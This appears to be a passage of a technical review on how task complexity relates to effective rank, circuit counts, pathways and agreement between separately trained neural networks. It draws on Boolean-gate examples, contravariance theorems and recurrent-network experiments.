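*The Rank the Task Demands* (Larson, 2026) tested whether the rank inside a network follows the rank its task requires. In each task, a network read a sequence of up to eight moves, such as rotations of a cube, and had to produce a matrix for their combined effect. The moves came from five groups, which are sets of moves that can be combined and undone. The smallest matrices that can give each move in a group its own matrix have 2, 3, 3, 4 and 5 dimensions. Larson gave each network two more dimensions than it needed, and training left them almost unused, with average effective ranks of 1.82, 2.82,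 2.83, 3.77 and 4.67.

The two groups that need three dimensions are the 24 rotations of a cube and the 60 rotations of an icosahedron. The icosahedron task is in a harder complexity class, yet the effective ranks were nearly identical. Rank therefore does not always track computational difficulty, in trained networks or in truth tables.

Larson also capped the rank during training. With a cap one below the required dimension, no output came close enough to its target to count as correct, which was mathematically certain given the threshold used. Networks capped at exactly the required dimension did about as well as uncapped ones, which was not guaranteed. But Larson trained the internal matrix directly towards a target of the required rank. Ordinary hidden layers have no such target, so their rank may follow the task less closely. The experiment also did not count circuits.

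### Equal accuracy, different rank

Parity, the extension of XOR to many bits, shows how much rank can vary when the task stays the same. In *Percolation of Data Constraints and Reorganization of Boolean Function States*, Ma (2026) trained transformers to report, at each position in an 11-bit string, whether the bits so far contained an odd number of 1s.

Ma then recorded a network's answers to all 2,048 strings and arranged the answers for each output in a table, with a row for every setting of the first five bits and a column for every setting of the last six. Each entry is 1 or −1. The table's effective Schmidt rank is its participation ratio, computed without subtracting means. A table of correct answers has rank 1, because each entry is a sign for its row multiplied by a sign for its column.

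Ma examined networks at many points during 24 training runs and averaged the rank over the last four outputs. Accuracy here is the share of strings with all 11 answers right.

| Accuracy | Range of effective Schmidt rank |
|---|---|
| 18% to 22% | 1.75 to 5.68 |
| 88% to 92% | 1.15 to 1.39 |
| above 99% | below 1.024 |

Some of this narrowing is inevitable, since a network that makes no mistakes must have a rank of 1. The spread at low accuracy is more informative because networks with the same accuracy had learned functions with very different structures. Accuracy alone therefore does not determine the rank of the learned function.

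The training data also affected the rank. Ma took 25 models trained on 64 examples, with an average rank of 9.4, and continued training copies of each on 1,216 more examples, which were either new or repeats of the old ones. After equal amounts of training, the copies with new examples had a rank 6.6 lower on average. Adding only 16 to 64 new examples raised the rank. The target was parity throughout, with a rank of 1.

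Effective Schmidt rank describes a network's outputs, so it differs from the rank of its hidden activations and does not count its circuits. It also reverses the usual order of difficulty. In a table with a row for each value of A and a column for each value of B, XOR has an effective Schmidt rank of 1, while AND has a rank of 2. Parity has the lowest possible rank, although no Boolean function is more sensitive.

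### Could effective rank predict the number of circuits?

One reason to expect task complexity to predict the number of circuits is that, when a task needs few dimensions, a wide network has room for redundant copies of the circuit that computes the answer.

Another reason comes from the argument by Chen and colleagues that some very different subgraphs must produce nearly the same output. These coincidences should be more common when the readout, the vector that determines the answer, uses fewer dimensions. If each dimension has ten distinguishable levels, two dimensions allow 100 different readouts and three allow 1,000. If the small XOR network's 262,144 subgraphs were spread evenly among them, about 2,600 would share each readout with two dimensions and about 260 with three. This extrapolates from Chen and colleagues' result, because real subgraphs would not spread evenly and the proof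 shows only that some faithful circuits with little overlap exist.

No published study appears to have compared effective rank with circuit counts in the same networks, so the link between them is still a hypothesis. Testing it would require holding other factors constant, especially width, because wider networks have both a higher maximum hidden rank and more subgraphs. Logic gates would make this fairly easy. AND, OR and NAND ("not both") together have an effective rank of 1.94, compared with 2.87 for AND, OR and IMP. Both sets have three outputs, and every gate in them has the same formula length, Fourier degree and total influence. If networks of the same shape had different numbers of circuits for the two sets, none of these measures could explain the difference.

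## Simpler tasks, fewer pathways and more redundant circuits

The most direct evidence that a task's complexity affects its circuits comes from *Characterizing Mechanistic Uniqueness and Identifiability Through Circuit Analysis*, a workshop paper from the machine-learning conference ICLR 2026. Researchers trained small feed-forward networks on Boolean tasks, varying the architecture and training, to find out when one network contains several equivalent circuits. They report that task complexity strongly predicts non-uniqueness, while methods that encourage sparse networks correlate only weakly with uniqueness. As the task gets simpler, the network collapses to one causal pathway and its circuits become more redundant.

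The paper's abstract states this result without giving numbers or defining "complexity" or "pathway", and it doesn't mention effective rank. It supports a claim about the direction of the trend, but not about how steep the trend is or which measure of complexity it holds for.

Simpler tasks make explanations less unique if a unique explanation means a single circuit, but more unique if it means a single pathway, so the direction of the effect is easy to misread. Some arithmetic on small hand-built networks shows how a simpler task can lead to more circuits and fewer pathways at once.

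### One pathway, many circuits

Suppose a network has m hidden units that all compute A AND B. The output unit adds up their values and answers 1 if the total is above 0.5. One hidden unit is enough and extra ones do no harm, so under zero ablation every non-empty set of these units is a perfect circuit. There are 2ᵐ ways to choose from m units, and one of them is to choose none, so the number of circuits is

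2ᵐ − 1

Three units give 7 circuits and five give 31. All of these circuits compute "both" and pass the result on, so the network has one pathway regardless of the number of units, m.

The formula applies only when each unit is strong enough to work alone. If five units each add only 0.2 to the output, a circuit needs at least three of them to get above 0.5, and the number of circuits falls from 31 to 16. Ten of the 16 are minimal, one for each way of picking three units from five. Any two of those ten share at least one unit, so no two of the network's 16 circuits are fully separate.

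A network can also have many circuits but no backup. Suppose one of four hidden units computes AND and the other three always output 0. The working unit forms a perfect circuit with any selection of the idle ones, which gives 2³ = 8 perfect circuits and again one pathway. If a researcher removes the working unit, the network always outputs 0, which is correct for only three of the four inputs. If all four units computed AND, the network would still be correct on every input after losing one. Complement accuracy, the task accuracy of what remains after a circuit is removed, is therefore 75% in the first case and 100% in the second. The phrase "increasingly redundant circuits" could describe either network.

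### Two pathways in the same space

XOR allows a comparison between copies of one method and two different methods. Each network in the table has four hidden units with values of 0 or 1 and answers 1 if the total at the output is above 0.5. The output adds the units' values, except that it subtracts "both" in the XOR networks.

| Network | What the four hidden units compute | Perfect circuits | Minimal circuits | Pathways |
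|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | "both", four times | 15 | 4 | 1 |
| XOR, copied | "at least one" twice, "both" twice | 7 | 4 | 1 |
| XOR, mixed | "at least one", "both", "A but not B", "B but not A" | 6 | 2 | 2 |

In the copied XOR network, a circuit works if it keeps one or more "at least one" units and at least as many "both" units. In the mixed network, four of the six perfect circuits contain "at least one" and "both", with or without either of the other units. The remaining two contain "A but not B" and "B but not A", either alone or with "both". Adding only "at least one" to "A but not B" and "B but not A" would break the circuit, because the total would be 1 when both inputs are 1.

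The mixed network has the most pathways and the fewest circuits. The AND network has the most circuits because a copy of AND takes up one unit, while a copy of either XOR method takes up two. For this reason, an easier task could leave a network with more circuits and fewer pathways, if training fills the spare units with copies instead of leaving them idle.

*Functional Degeneracy in Neural Networks* (2026) provides some evidence that spare capacity becomes some kind of redundancy. In its main experiments, a student network learns to reproduce the outputs of a teacher network. The teacher's width sets the task's complexity, so the researcher knows in advance how much spare capacity the student has. The study measures how many independent directions in the space of the student's weights matter for preserving what it has learned. Widening the student beyond the teacher's width kept adding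 weights, but this number grew much more slowly than before.

The same study tried three pruning methods, which delete weights that a network seems not to need. All three kept more and more weights as the student grew wider than the teacher. Pruning can therefore leave considerable redundancy, so a pruned network is not necessarily a minimal circuit. These results don't show how many circuits or pathways the student had, because the redundant weights could be idle or could be spare copies.

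### Learning up to six gates at once

Méloux and colleagues had already tested one version of the idea. They trained networks with three units in each hidden layer on one to six logic gates at once, with an output for each gate. The number of explanations fell significantly as the number of gates rose to four, then levelled off.

If the number of gates is a fair measure of complexity, this fits the claim that simpler tasks have more circuits. The fall in the number of circuits is more impressive because the number of possible circuits was rising. Each extra gate adds three connections, so going from one gate to six raises the number of connections from 18 to 33 and the number of subgraphs from 262,144 to about 8.6 billion.

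The fall may occur because learning more gates leaves a network with fewer spare units, or simply because the test is stricter, since each circuit has more outputs to match.

A researcher could separate these explanations by taking a network that has learned four gates and counting the circuits for its AND output alone. Without the connections to the other outputs, it has the same 18 connections as a network trained only on AND, and its circuits are judged by the same test. If it still has fewer circuits than the AND-only network, learning the other gates changed how it computes AND. If the two counts are similar, the drop in circuits came mainly from the stricter test.

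### Why the fall might stop at four

The levelling-off may reflect the number of dimensions available to the gates, though this conjecture still needs to be tested. With each column's mean subtracted, the truth tables of two-input gates have a rank of at most 3, so once the rank reaches 3, another gate adds an output but no new dimension.

That point comes at about four gates. The 14 non-constant gates form seven pairs, each a gate and its negation. The two gates in a pair share a dimension, because one column is the other with its signs reversed. Three gates from different pairs usually have a rank of 3, but for six of the 35 ways to choose three pairs, the rank is only 2, as with AND, OR and XOR. Four gates from different pairs always have a rank of 3, so a fifth never adds a dimension.

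If a set can include a gate and its negation, the rank sometimes takes more gates to reach 3, but the average is still close to 3 by the fourth gate. The table gives the average rank for distinct gates drawn at random from the 14.

| Number of gates | Average rank |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1.92 |
| 3 | 2.64 |
| 4 | 2.91 |
| 5 | 2.98 |
| 6 | 3.00 |

If each new dimension uses up some of the network's spare capacity, the number of explanations should fall quickly at first and change little after the fourth gate. Méloux and colleagues found roughly this pattern. But their hidden layers had three units, so the networks might have run out of spare units at about the same point for some other reason.

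The proposed mechanism also has a problem. A circuit's outputs only need to be on the right side of a cut-off, and that can take fewer dimensions than the truth tables have. For example, the truth tables of OR, A and AND together have rank 3, but a single hidden unit with the value 2A + B is enough for all of them. Its value is 0, 1, 2 or 3, so a cut-off of 0.5 gives OR, 1.5 gives A, and 2.5 gives AND. A circuit therefore doesn't always have to keep three hidden units to compute targets of rank 3.

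One test of the conjecture would be to compare networks trained on AND, OR and NAND (rank 2) with networks trained on AND, OR and IMP (rank 3). The conjecture predicts more explanations for the first set. It also predicts that with three-input gates, where the rank can reach 7, the number of explanations would keep falling for longer, provided the hidden layers were wide enough.

### Changing the gate instead of the number of gates

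Méloux and colleagues also varied the gate, training single-output networks of the same width on AND, OR, XOR or IMP. Over 100 experiments, they split the total number of interpretations into the number of circuits and the average number of interpretations per circuit, and the mappings into the number of algorithms and the average number of mappings per algorithm. They plotted the results for each gate but didn't rank the gates in the accompanying text.

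The number of algorithms is the closest measure in these experiments to a count of pathways, but it can be too high. This happened with the XOR network whose four formulas were all versions of "at least one, and not both".

This experiment could test whether complexity matters by comparing XOR with the other three gates. AND, OR and IMP are equally complex by formula length, Fourier degree and total influence, since negating inputs or outputs turns any of them into any other. Another hand-built example shows that zero ablation can still give them very different numbers of circuits, which complexity alone would not explain. Each network in the example has three identical hidden units that each compute the whole gate, and it outputs 1 if any of them does. With nine connections, each network has 512 subgraphs.

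| Gate | A hidden unit is 1 when | Its value if it loses A | Its value if it loses B | Perfect circuits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | A + B > 1.5 | always 0 | always 0 | 169 |
| OR | A + B > 0.5 | B | A | 205 |
| IMP | B − A > −0.5 | always 1 | not A | 91 |

For AND, only one of the eight ways to keep or remove a unit's three connections leaves the unit working, and the other seven make it contribute nothing. There are therefore 8³ − 7³ = 169 perfect circuits. An OR unit that loses one input can still contribute, because it passes on the other input and a second unit can supply the missing one. An IMP unit that loses A breaks the network, because the unit always outputs 1 and so the whole network does too.

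Each full network contains three copies of one unit, and the gates are equally complex, yet one network has more than twice as many perfect circuits as another. This happens because zero ablation sets missing inputs to 0, which makes an AND unit output 0 but can make an IMP unit always output 1. Trained networks will have different weights and circuit counts. Still, complexity would be a convincing explanation for a difference in the number of circuits between AND and XOR networks only if that difference were larger than those among AND, OR and IMP.

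The algorithm-first search has its own bias, because some gates have more possible formulas than others. A formula can compute two intermediate gates from A and B and combine them with a third gate. With 16 choices for each gate, there are 4,096 such formulas. AND, OR and IMP each come from 216 of them and XOR comes from 168, so a search that tried them all would have more chances to find an algorithm for AND than for XOR. The number of formulas depends on how evenly the gate's truth table divides into 0s and 1s, not on the gate's complexity, since simply copying A also has 168.

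### Can both findings hold?

Both studies suggest that simpler tasks have more circuits, at least if learning fewer gates counts as a simpler task. Méloux and colleagues' totals neither support nor contradict the claim about a single pathway, because they include both different algorithms and different placements and interpretations of the same algorithm.

A small extension of the earlier formula shows why the total can't settle the matter. Suppose a network has P pathways, with m₁ copies of one, m₂ of the next and so on. If each copy is enough alone and does no harm alongside the others, the number of circuits is

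2^(m₁ + m₂ + … + m_P) − 1

Five copies of one pathway give 31 circuits, while two copies of each of two pathways give 15. If the single-pathway network had learned a simple task and the other a harder one, both findings would hold, because the harder task would have twice as many pathways and about half as many circuits. But four copies of one pathway would also give 15 circuits, so the number of pathways can't be inferred from the total number of circuits.

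Complexity alone may not determine the number of pathways. Méloux and colleagues' two XOR networks had the same shape and learned the same gate, yet only the first had perfect mappings for both XOR methods. If those mappings reflect two separate pathways, which is uncertain, chance differences in training can make the difference between one pathway and two.

### What to measure

A proper test would train many networks of the same shape on each task. For each network, it would count the minimal circuits, which have no useless additions, and the groups those circuits form when copies of the same pathway count as one. Bayat Makou and colleagues group circuits in language models in a similar way, treating those with different structures but interchangeable functions as members of one equivalence class.

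The rule for grouping circuits has to depend on their internal computations. A swap like those used to compute interchange intervention accuracy can distinguish the two XOR methods. It takes a hidden unit's value from a run with both inputs at 1 and inserts it into a run with both inputs at 0. If the circuit uses "at least one" and "both", swapping the "at least one" value changes the answer from 0 to 1. If it uses "A but not B" and "B but not A", neither swap changes the answer, because both units are 0 in both runs.

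If the workshop paper's claim is right, then as tasks get simpler, the number of groups should fall towards one and the number of minimal circuits in each group should rise. If only the number of perfect circuits rose, the extra circuits would probably be old ones with idle parts added. If AND and XOR networks had the same number of groups, comparing those two tasks would show no collapse to one pathway.

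Also measuring complement accuracy would show whether the copies can replace each other. In the example where five units each add 0.2, there are ten minimal circuits of three units each, but removing any one circuit leaves only two units, which is too few to compute AND.

### From two inputs to larger tasks

Two-input gates are convenient because researchers can test every input and often every circuit, but these gates offer very little variety. The table counts two functions as the same type if reordering the inputs, or negating inputs or the output, turns one into the other.

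| Inputs | Input combinations | Boolean functions | Types of function | Highest rank after subtracting means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 16 | 4 | 3 |
| 3 | 8 | 256 | 14 | 7 |
| 4 | 16 | 65,536 | 222 | 15 |
| 5 | 32 | 4,294,967,296 | 616,126 | 31 |

The four types of two-input gate are constants, copies of one input, AND-like gates and XOR-like gates. Only the last two use both inputs, so a study of single two-input gates has two levels of complexity to compare, apart from trivial tasks. It can show that AND and XOR differ in their number of circuits, but not that this number changes steadily with complexity. Training on several gates at once adds more levels, but it also changes the number of outputs.

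Larger tasks also allow more pathways. To compute the XOR of three bits, a network can combine any two of them first and then add the third, so there are three possible orders. With five bits there are 105 ways to group the steps, and a network could also count the 1s instead of pairing bits. Two bits can be paired in only one way, so harder tasks may allow more pathways than two-input gates suggest, though a network won't necessarily learn more than one.

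Choosing tasks also becomes harder as the number of inputs grows. Talpir and Schneidman drew their random five-input functions by setting each of the 32 outputs to 0 or 1 with equal probability. This works well for estimating what networks can do with a typical function, but poorly for studying simple ones. Half of all two-input functions are AND-like, but only 64 of the 4.3 billion five-input functions are the AND of all five inputs or a version of it with negations. A random sample of a few thousand would almost certainly miss those 64, so a study of complexity would have to choose its simple tasks deliberately.

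A practical next step would be to test networks with three inputs. A network with three inputs, two hidden layers of three units and one output is the same size as the back part of the digit network, which Méloux and colleagues have already searched. It could be trained on 14 types of function instead of four, all with one output, so a researcher could vary complexity without also changing the number of outputs each circuit must compute correctly.

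## Harder tasks and agreement between separately trained networks

Chance differences in training can affect how a network computes its answer, and may have done so in Méloux and colleagues' two XOR networks. A popular idea in neuroscience is that chance has less effect on harder tasks, so separately trained networks agree more as their task gets harder. If so, task difficulty would predict solution degeneracy, which is how much separately trained networks differ.

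### The contravariance principle

Cao and Yamins (2021; journal version 2024) proposed the contravariance principle in *Explanatory models in neuroscience*. According to this principle, a network of a given size has fewer ways to solve a hard task than an easy one, so any two solutions to the hard task are more likely to be similar. Cao and Yamins wanted to explain why networks trained only to perform a task, such as recognising objects, often develop internal activity like that of the brain areas that perform the same task.

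Part of the principle follows from logic. Adding a requirement to a task cannot enlarge the set of solutions, because every network that solves the new version also solves the old one. But the solutions that remain can differ more from one another on average. Suppose ten solutions sit at positions 1 to 10 on a line. The average distance between pairs is about 3.7. If a new requirement removes all but the first and last, the remaining two are 9 apart.

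A harder task is also not always an easier task with something added. In *Charting and Navigating the Space of Solutions for Recurrent Neural Networks* (2021), Turner, Dabholkar and Barak trained networks on three timing and memory tasks. Before the training, they saw reasons to expect that a complex task might force every network into the same solution, but also that it might allow several algorithms. For example, the steps for computing the XOR of three bits can be done in three orders.

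### Why a used unit has to match

Yamins and Nayebi's *Contravariance Theory* (2026) formalizes the principle as theorems. The main results cover networks whose units apply ReLU, which replaces negative totals with zero, or softplus, a smooth version of ReLU. The theorems compare corresponding layers of two networks, using each unit's total before the ReLU.

Two layers are weakly aligned if a single linear formula converts the totals in one into the totals in the other, for every input and without losing information. They are strongly aligned if each unit in one layer matches one particular unit in the other, apart from a change of scale. Suppose network A's layer has two units with totals u and v, and network B's layer has two units with totals u + v and u − v. The layers are weakly aligned, because half the sum of B's totals is u and half their difference is v, but they are not strongly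 aligned, because both of B's units mix u with v.

This difference matters once the ReLU is applied. When v is fixed at 1 and u rises from −2 to 2, A's first unit outputs 0 until u reaches 0 and then climbs, so its graph bends at u = 0. B's totals are u + 1 and u − 1, so its outputs bend at u = −1 and u = 1. Every weighted sum of B's outputs is a straight line between those two points, so none can reproduce A's bend at 0. If A's next layer uses the first unit's output, it will contain a bend that B's next layer lacks, and the two networks will no longer be even weakly aligned at that layer.

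Two networks that are weakly aligned both before and after a ReLU must therefore have their bends in the same places. Each bend belongs to a particular unit, so the units must match too.

This argument works only for units that the network uses. A ReLU unit is used if its total is positive for some inputs and negative for others, and if the next layer gives its output a non-zero weight. If u and v were positive for every input, the ReLU would never change them, and B could mix them without consequences.

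### The number of units a task requires

Yamins and Nayebi measure a task's difficulty by how many used units it requires. For a chosen layer, m(ε) is the smallest number of used units with which a network of the given architecture can reach a loss of ε or lower, where loss is the error score that training reduces.

For example, suppose a network has one input and one hidden layer of ReLU units, and its task is to reproduce a zigzag line with five corners. Each unit adds at most one bend, so an exact copy requires at least five units. If ε is large enough for the network to smooth over a small corner, m(ε) may be lower. The measure therefore depends on the tolerance and the architecture as well as the task, unlike formula length or total influence.

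The first theorem applies to two networks, A and B, that are weakly aligned at one layer and at the next. If A's loss is at most ε, then

AxisAlign ≥ m(ε)/d

where AxisAlign is the share of A's units in the first of those layers that have a match in B, and d is the number of units A has there.

If a layer has 100 units and the task requires 80 used units, at least 80% of A's units have a match in B. If the task requires only five, the guarantee falls to 5%. The other 95 units might also match, but the task does not require it. The guarantee depends as much on width as on difficulty, so a task that requires 80 units guarantees only 8% in a layer of 1,000.

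The theorem assumes weak alignment and shows that a hard task turns this loose agreement into a much closer one. It doesn't show that hard tasks make networks agree in the first place. Real networks are never perfectly aligned, so Yamins and Nayebi also prove an approximate version, in which errors in the weak alignment reduce the guaranteed share. How much they reduce it depends on constants that Yamins and Nayebi have not yet calculated for any standard architecture.

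### Zippering

A second group of theorems concerns where the weak alignment might come from. Thobani and colleagues had trained several copies of an image-recognition network from different random starting weights. According to Yamins and Nayebi, a linear formula converted one copy's activity into another's quite well before each nonlinearity and much less well after it. The next layer of weights then restored the alignment. The researchers called this alternation zippering because it resembles the teeth of a zip.

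Yamins and Nayebi prove that, under certain conditions, two networks that are weakly aligned at their last layer must be strongly aligned at every earlier layer. In their proof, each unit's total input is a weighted sum of the previous layer's nonlinear outputs. If no unit is redundant, there is essentially only one way to write those totals as such a sum, so the two networks must be using the same units. The same argument then applies one layer earlier.

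Equal accuracy is not enough to start this process. Two networks can give every image the same label but score the labels quite differently, and their last layers may then not be weakly aligned.

The networks must also be minimal, which roughly means that no unit in a layer duplicates what other units there provide, and they must avoid certain exceptional settings of the weights. For instance, a network could scramble its values in one layer and unscramble them in a later one, and two networks could do this at different depths while producing identical outputs. Yamins and Nayebi prove that in minimal networks such cases are either impossible or so rare that weights drawn at random would never produce one. But training doesn't draw weights at random, and they leave open whether it favours the exceptions.

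Small errors can also grow on the way back through the network. In the approximate version of the theorem, the share of units that match in a given layer is at least

1 − e² × (product of L² over the layers in between) / ((1 − θ)² d)

Here e is the mismatch at the last layer, L limits how much a mismatch can grow when traced back through one layer, θ is how closely two units must agree to count as a match, and d is the width. An invented example with d = 100, θ = 0.9, e = 0.05 and L = 2 for every layer shows how the guarantee decays.

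| Layers back from the last | Guaranteed share of matching units |
|---|---|
| 1 | 99% |
| 3 | 84% |
| 4 | 36% |
| 5 | none |

Whether trained networks are close to minimal is an open question. Yamins and Nayebi expect that m(ε)/d is often moderate or high in practice, because language models keep improving as they get bigger, which suggests that the extra units are useful. This evidence is indirect, since a bigger model can improve and still contain a lot of duplication. Even GPT-2 small has backup heads.

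### An experiment with 3,400 networks

Huang and colleagues tested the contravariance principle on recurrent networks. They ran 68 experiments, each with 50 networks that differed only in their random starting weights (3,400 networks in total). They trained each network until its error fell to a threshold set for the task, so that the networks being compared performed about equally well.

| Task | What the network has to do | Ways of making it more complex |
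|---|---|---|
| N-bit flip-flop | Remember the last non-zero signal on each of N channels | More channels |
| Delayed discrimination | Say which of two pulses, separated by a delay, was larger | More channels, a longer delay, or also reporting the size of the difference |
| Sine wave generation | Produce a wave at the frequency the input specifies | More channels or more frequencies |
| Path integration | Keep track of a position from speed and direction | Three dimensions instead of two |

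They therefore raised complexity in three ways: by adding inputs and outputs, by increasing the demand on memory, and by adding a second objective.

They compared the networks' behaviour, weights and dynamics (how activity changes over time). For behaviour, they tested each network on sequences about twice as long as those in training and measured how much the errors varied from network to network. For weights, they renumbered the units of one network to match another as well as possible, then measured the distance between the two sets of recurrent weights. For dynamics, they used Dynamical Similarity Analysis, which fits each network with a matrix that predicts the next moment's activity from recent activity. It then measures how much two of these matrices differ after the best possible rotation. The degeneracy is the average distance over all 1,225 pairs of the fifty networks.

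As the tasks became more complex, the networks' dynamics and their behaviour on long sequences became more alike, but their weights became less alike. Huang and colleagues tested gated recurrent networks, a more elaborate design, on one task and found the same effects on dynamics and weights. These effects also appeared in networks that learned to predict a chaotic system with 16, 24 or 32 variables.

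### How large is the effect?

Huang and colleagues plot the distances between networks but don't list the values, so the size of the trend is hard to state. They do list a noise floor for the measure of dynamics, which they found by splitting each network's activity in half and measuring the distance between the halves. That distance would be zero if the measure were perfect.

| Task | Noise floor at the lowest complexity (95% interval) | Noise floor at the highest complexity (95% interval) |
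|---|---|---|
| N-bit flip-flop | 0.011–0.013 | 0.006–0.009 |
| Delayed discrimination | 0.039–0.064 | 0.025–0.032 |
| Sine wave generation | 0.057–0.102 | 0.048–0.073 |
| Path integration | 0.023–0.037 | 0.010–0.018 |

Distances between different networks were about ten times larger on average, so the networks did differ. But the midpoint of the noise interval also fell with complexity in all four tasks, so some of the fall in distances between networks might come from a change in the scale of the measure. Dividing each distance by its noise floor would be a simple way to check this.

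The result also depends on the measure. When Huang and colleagues compared patterns of activity but ignored how one pattern leads to the next, task complexity had no consistent effect. They argue that this is expected, because a recurrent network computes through changes over time, and that the static measure might be more useful for feed-forward networks. Most of the exhaustive circuit counts come from feed-forward networks, where the trend in dynamics may not hold.

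"Harder" is also an imprecise description of some of the manipulations. A three-bit flip-flop is three independent one-bit flip-flops, so the network has more to do, but no single output is harder to compute. In another task, a network that reports only the sign of a difference can discard its size. Requiring the size as well rules out every solution that does so, so the remaining solutions will probably be more alike in at least that respect.

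The evidence on memory is less settled. In the 2024 version of the study, Huang and colleagues reported that changing the delay in the delayed discrimination task did not affect the degeneracy of the dynamics, but they now list a longer delay among the changes that made dynamics more consistent.

One result in the 2024 version bears on effective rank. As each task became more complex, it took more principal components (perpendicular directions ordered by how much variation they capture) to account for 95% of the variance in the hidden activity. So networks with higher-dimensional activity also had more similar dynamics. Because complexity changed too, the experiment can't show whether dimensionality would predict agreement between networks when the task stays the same.

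### Why the weights move apart

Networks can become more alike in what they do while their weights become less alike. One of two reasons Huang and colleagues suggest is that a complex task takes more independent weight adjustments to solve, so its solutions lie further apart in the space of possible weights.

The other is that a complex task forces each network to move further from its starting weights. A network can sometimes solve a task with its initial random features, which researchers call lazy learning. When those features aren't good enough, it has to build new ones, which they call feature learning. The 2024 version confirmed that networks ended up further from their starting weights as complexity increased.

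Networks that move further from their starting points can end up further apart. In a space with thousands of dimensions, unrelated directions are nearly always close to perpendicular. Suppose two networks start 10 units apart, and each moves at right angles to the other's path and to the line between them. They finish √(10² + 3² + 3²) ≈ 10.9 units apart if each moves 3 units, and about 15.1 units apart if each moves 8.

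To test whether feature learning itself has this effect, Huang and colleagues kept the task fixed and adjusted a setting that controls how strongly a network learns new features. Stronger feature learning made the networks' dynamics more alike and their weights less alike, as greater task complexity had. But it also made their behaviour on long sequences more varied. They suspect that these networks fit the training task too closely and became sensitive to any departure from it. Networks with similar dynamics on familiar inputs can therefore behave differently on new ones.

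Yamins and Nayebi interpret the result as support for their theory, because a hard task can determine the computation even when many sets of weights implement it. They say the weights can differ because units are renumbered, rescaled, redundant or unused. Renumbering can't explain much of this result, because Huang and colleagues had already corrected for it. Redundant units might explain it, but neither study measured them.

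### Width and regularisation

Huang and colleagues also varied the width of the networks and added two kinds of regularisation, penalties during training that favour some solutions over others. One pushed individual weights to zero, and the other pushed the weight matrix towards a low rank. The table gives the effect of increasing each factor.

| Factor increased | Dynamics | Weights | Behaviour on long sequences |
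|---|---|---|---|
| Task complexity | More alike | Less alike | More alike |
| Feature learning | More alike | Less alike | Less alike |
| Width, with feature learning held constant | More alike | More alike | More alike |
| Sparsity or low-rank regularisation | More alike | More alike | More alike |

A natural explanation for the regularisation results, which Huang and colleagues also give, is that the penalties remove features the task doesn't need, and those features can differ from one network to the next.

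The finding that wider networks vary less is less intuitive, because a wider network has more ways to solve the task. Huang and colleagues had expected it, reasoning that extra weights make it easier for training to escape from poor solutions. But the 2024 version of their study reported that larger networks varied more in both dynamics and weights on delayed discrimination. The later experiments hold feature learning constant, which the earlier ones did not. This difference can't fully explain the reversal, because the later version also finds that wider networks vary less when they are trained ordinarily. The exception is the flip-flop task, where the widest networks learned fewer new features and their dynamics became less alike.

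The guarantee of m(ε)/d gets weaker as d grows, so it gives no reason to expect agreement to increase with width, although strong agreement is compatible with a weak guarantee.

### One task, several algorithms

Modular addition is the best-known example of a task that neural networks can learn to solve with different algorithms. It is ordinary addition that starts again from zero at some number, like the hours on a clock. In 2023, Zhong and colleagues described two algorithms that small transformers learn for the task, which they named the clock and the pizza.

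The clock and pizza algorithms both place the numbers around a circle, such as a 12-hour clock face. The clock algorithm adds the angles of the two numbers. For 3 + 5, it adds 90° and 150° to get 240°, or 8 o'clock. The pizza algorithm takes the point halfway between the two numbers. This midpoint lies in the direction of 4 for both 3 + 5 and 2 + 6, and in the opposite direction, toward 10, for 9 + 11. All three sums equal 8 on the clock face, and all three midpoints lie on the line that joins 4 and 10. The network can therefore get the answer from the line, which resembles a cut across a pizza.

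On a clock face, the midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre of the circle. The pizza algorithm can't get an answer from this point, because it lies on every line the algorithm uses to tell answers apart. The clock algorithm doesn't have this problem, and a network using the pizza algorithm can avoid it by placing the numbers on several circles in different orders. Zhong and colleagues found that small changes in a network's settings or starting weights could switch it from one algorithm to the other, and that some networks ran several algorithms in parallel.

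Turner and colleagues found similar variety in recurrent networks. They trained 400 networks on each of three tasks, with 20 to 50 hidden units, and reduced each network's dynamics to a small diagram of its states and the inputs that move it between them. For each task, the 400 diagrams took only a few forms. In one task, a network receives two pulses and must produce a third after the same interval. Some networks used separate states for the two intervals. Others used the same sequence of states for both, in effect counting down from the longest interval in training and returning to an earlier point in the count when the second pulse arrived.

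These two methods give the same output on the training intervals, which ranged from 20 to 50 steps. Their outputs differ when the second pulse arrives late, because a network that is already counting down finishes and responds before the pulse.

One of Turner and colleagues' tasks was delayed discrimination, which Huang and colleagues also used. Some networks remembered the first pulse by settling into a nearly constant state, and others by settling into a repeating cycle. The two studies don't conflict, because the average distance between networks can fall as a task gets more complex even if there are several distinct types of solution at every level of complexity. An average over 1,225 pairs can hide such types, because it could be the same for 50 networks that all differ slightly as for two tight groups that differ a lot from each other.

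*Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks* (2026) similarly reports that several internal structures emerged for the same task and loss, although one feature, the relative independence of the units behind the theta rhythm, was largely the same in every training run.

### Solutions that training rarely finds

Separately trained networks sometimes reach the same solution even when very different solutions exist. Qian and Pehlevan (2025), in *Discovering Alternative Solutions Beyond the Simplicity Bias in Recurrent Neural Networks*, trained 40 networks to keep a running total of one of two noisy signals, with a cue indicating which one. The networks' starting weights differed in both scale and random values. All 40 found the same solution, which stores the total as a position along a line of nearly constant states, with a separate line for each cue.

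Qian and Pehlevan then trained another network with a penalty for resembling the first:

new loss = task loss + λ × S

S is the share of the first network's activity that a linear formula can predict from the new network's activity, leaving out the part that directly drives the output. λ sets the strength of the penalty. Training can then penalize a third network for resembling either of the first two, and so on.

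The penalty applies to predicting the old network from the new one. If it applied to the reverse prediction, the new network could keep a complete copy of the old solution and reduce the penalty by adding irrelevant activity that can't be predicted from the old network. In the direction used, the penalty would still detect the copy because the old solution could be predicted from it.

The penalised networks solved the task with activity that oscillated instead of resting on a line, and the shape of the oscillation depended on the cue. On the three-bit flip-flop, ordinary networks store each combination of bits as a stable state, but the penalised ones kept the memory in activity that never settled. Some of these solutions did better than the standard one in difficult conditions or on inputs unlike those in training.

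This weakens one reading of Huang and colleagues' results. One of their tasks, the three-bit flip-flop, has at least one family of solutions that ordinary training does not seem to reach. Trained networks may therefore agree as much because training favors certain solutions as because few solutions exist. The contravariance principle concerns the solutions that exist, but an experiment that trains networks in the usual way samples only those that training tends to find.

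In *Efficiency and Robustness Partition the Solution Space for Memory in Recurrent Networks*, Qian and Pehlevan (2026) studied linear networks that receive a number and have to output it after a delay. A network with 100 units has 10,200 weights, but this trivial memory task imposes only one equation on them.

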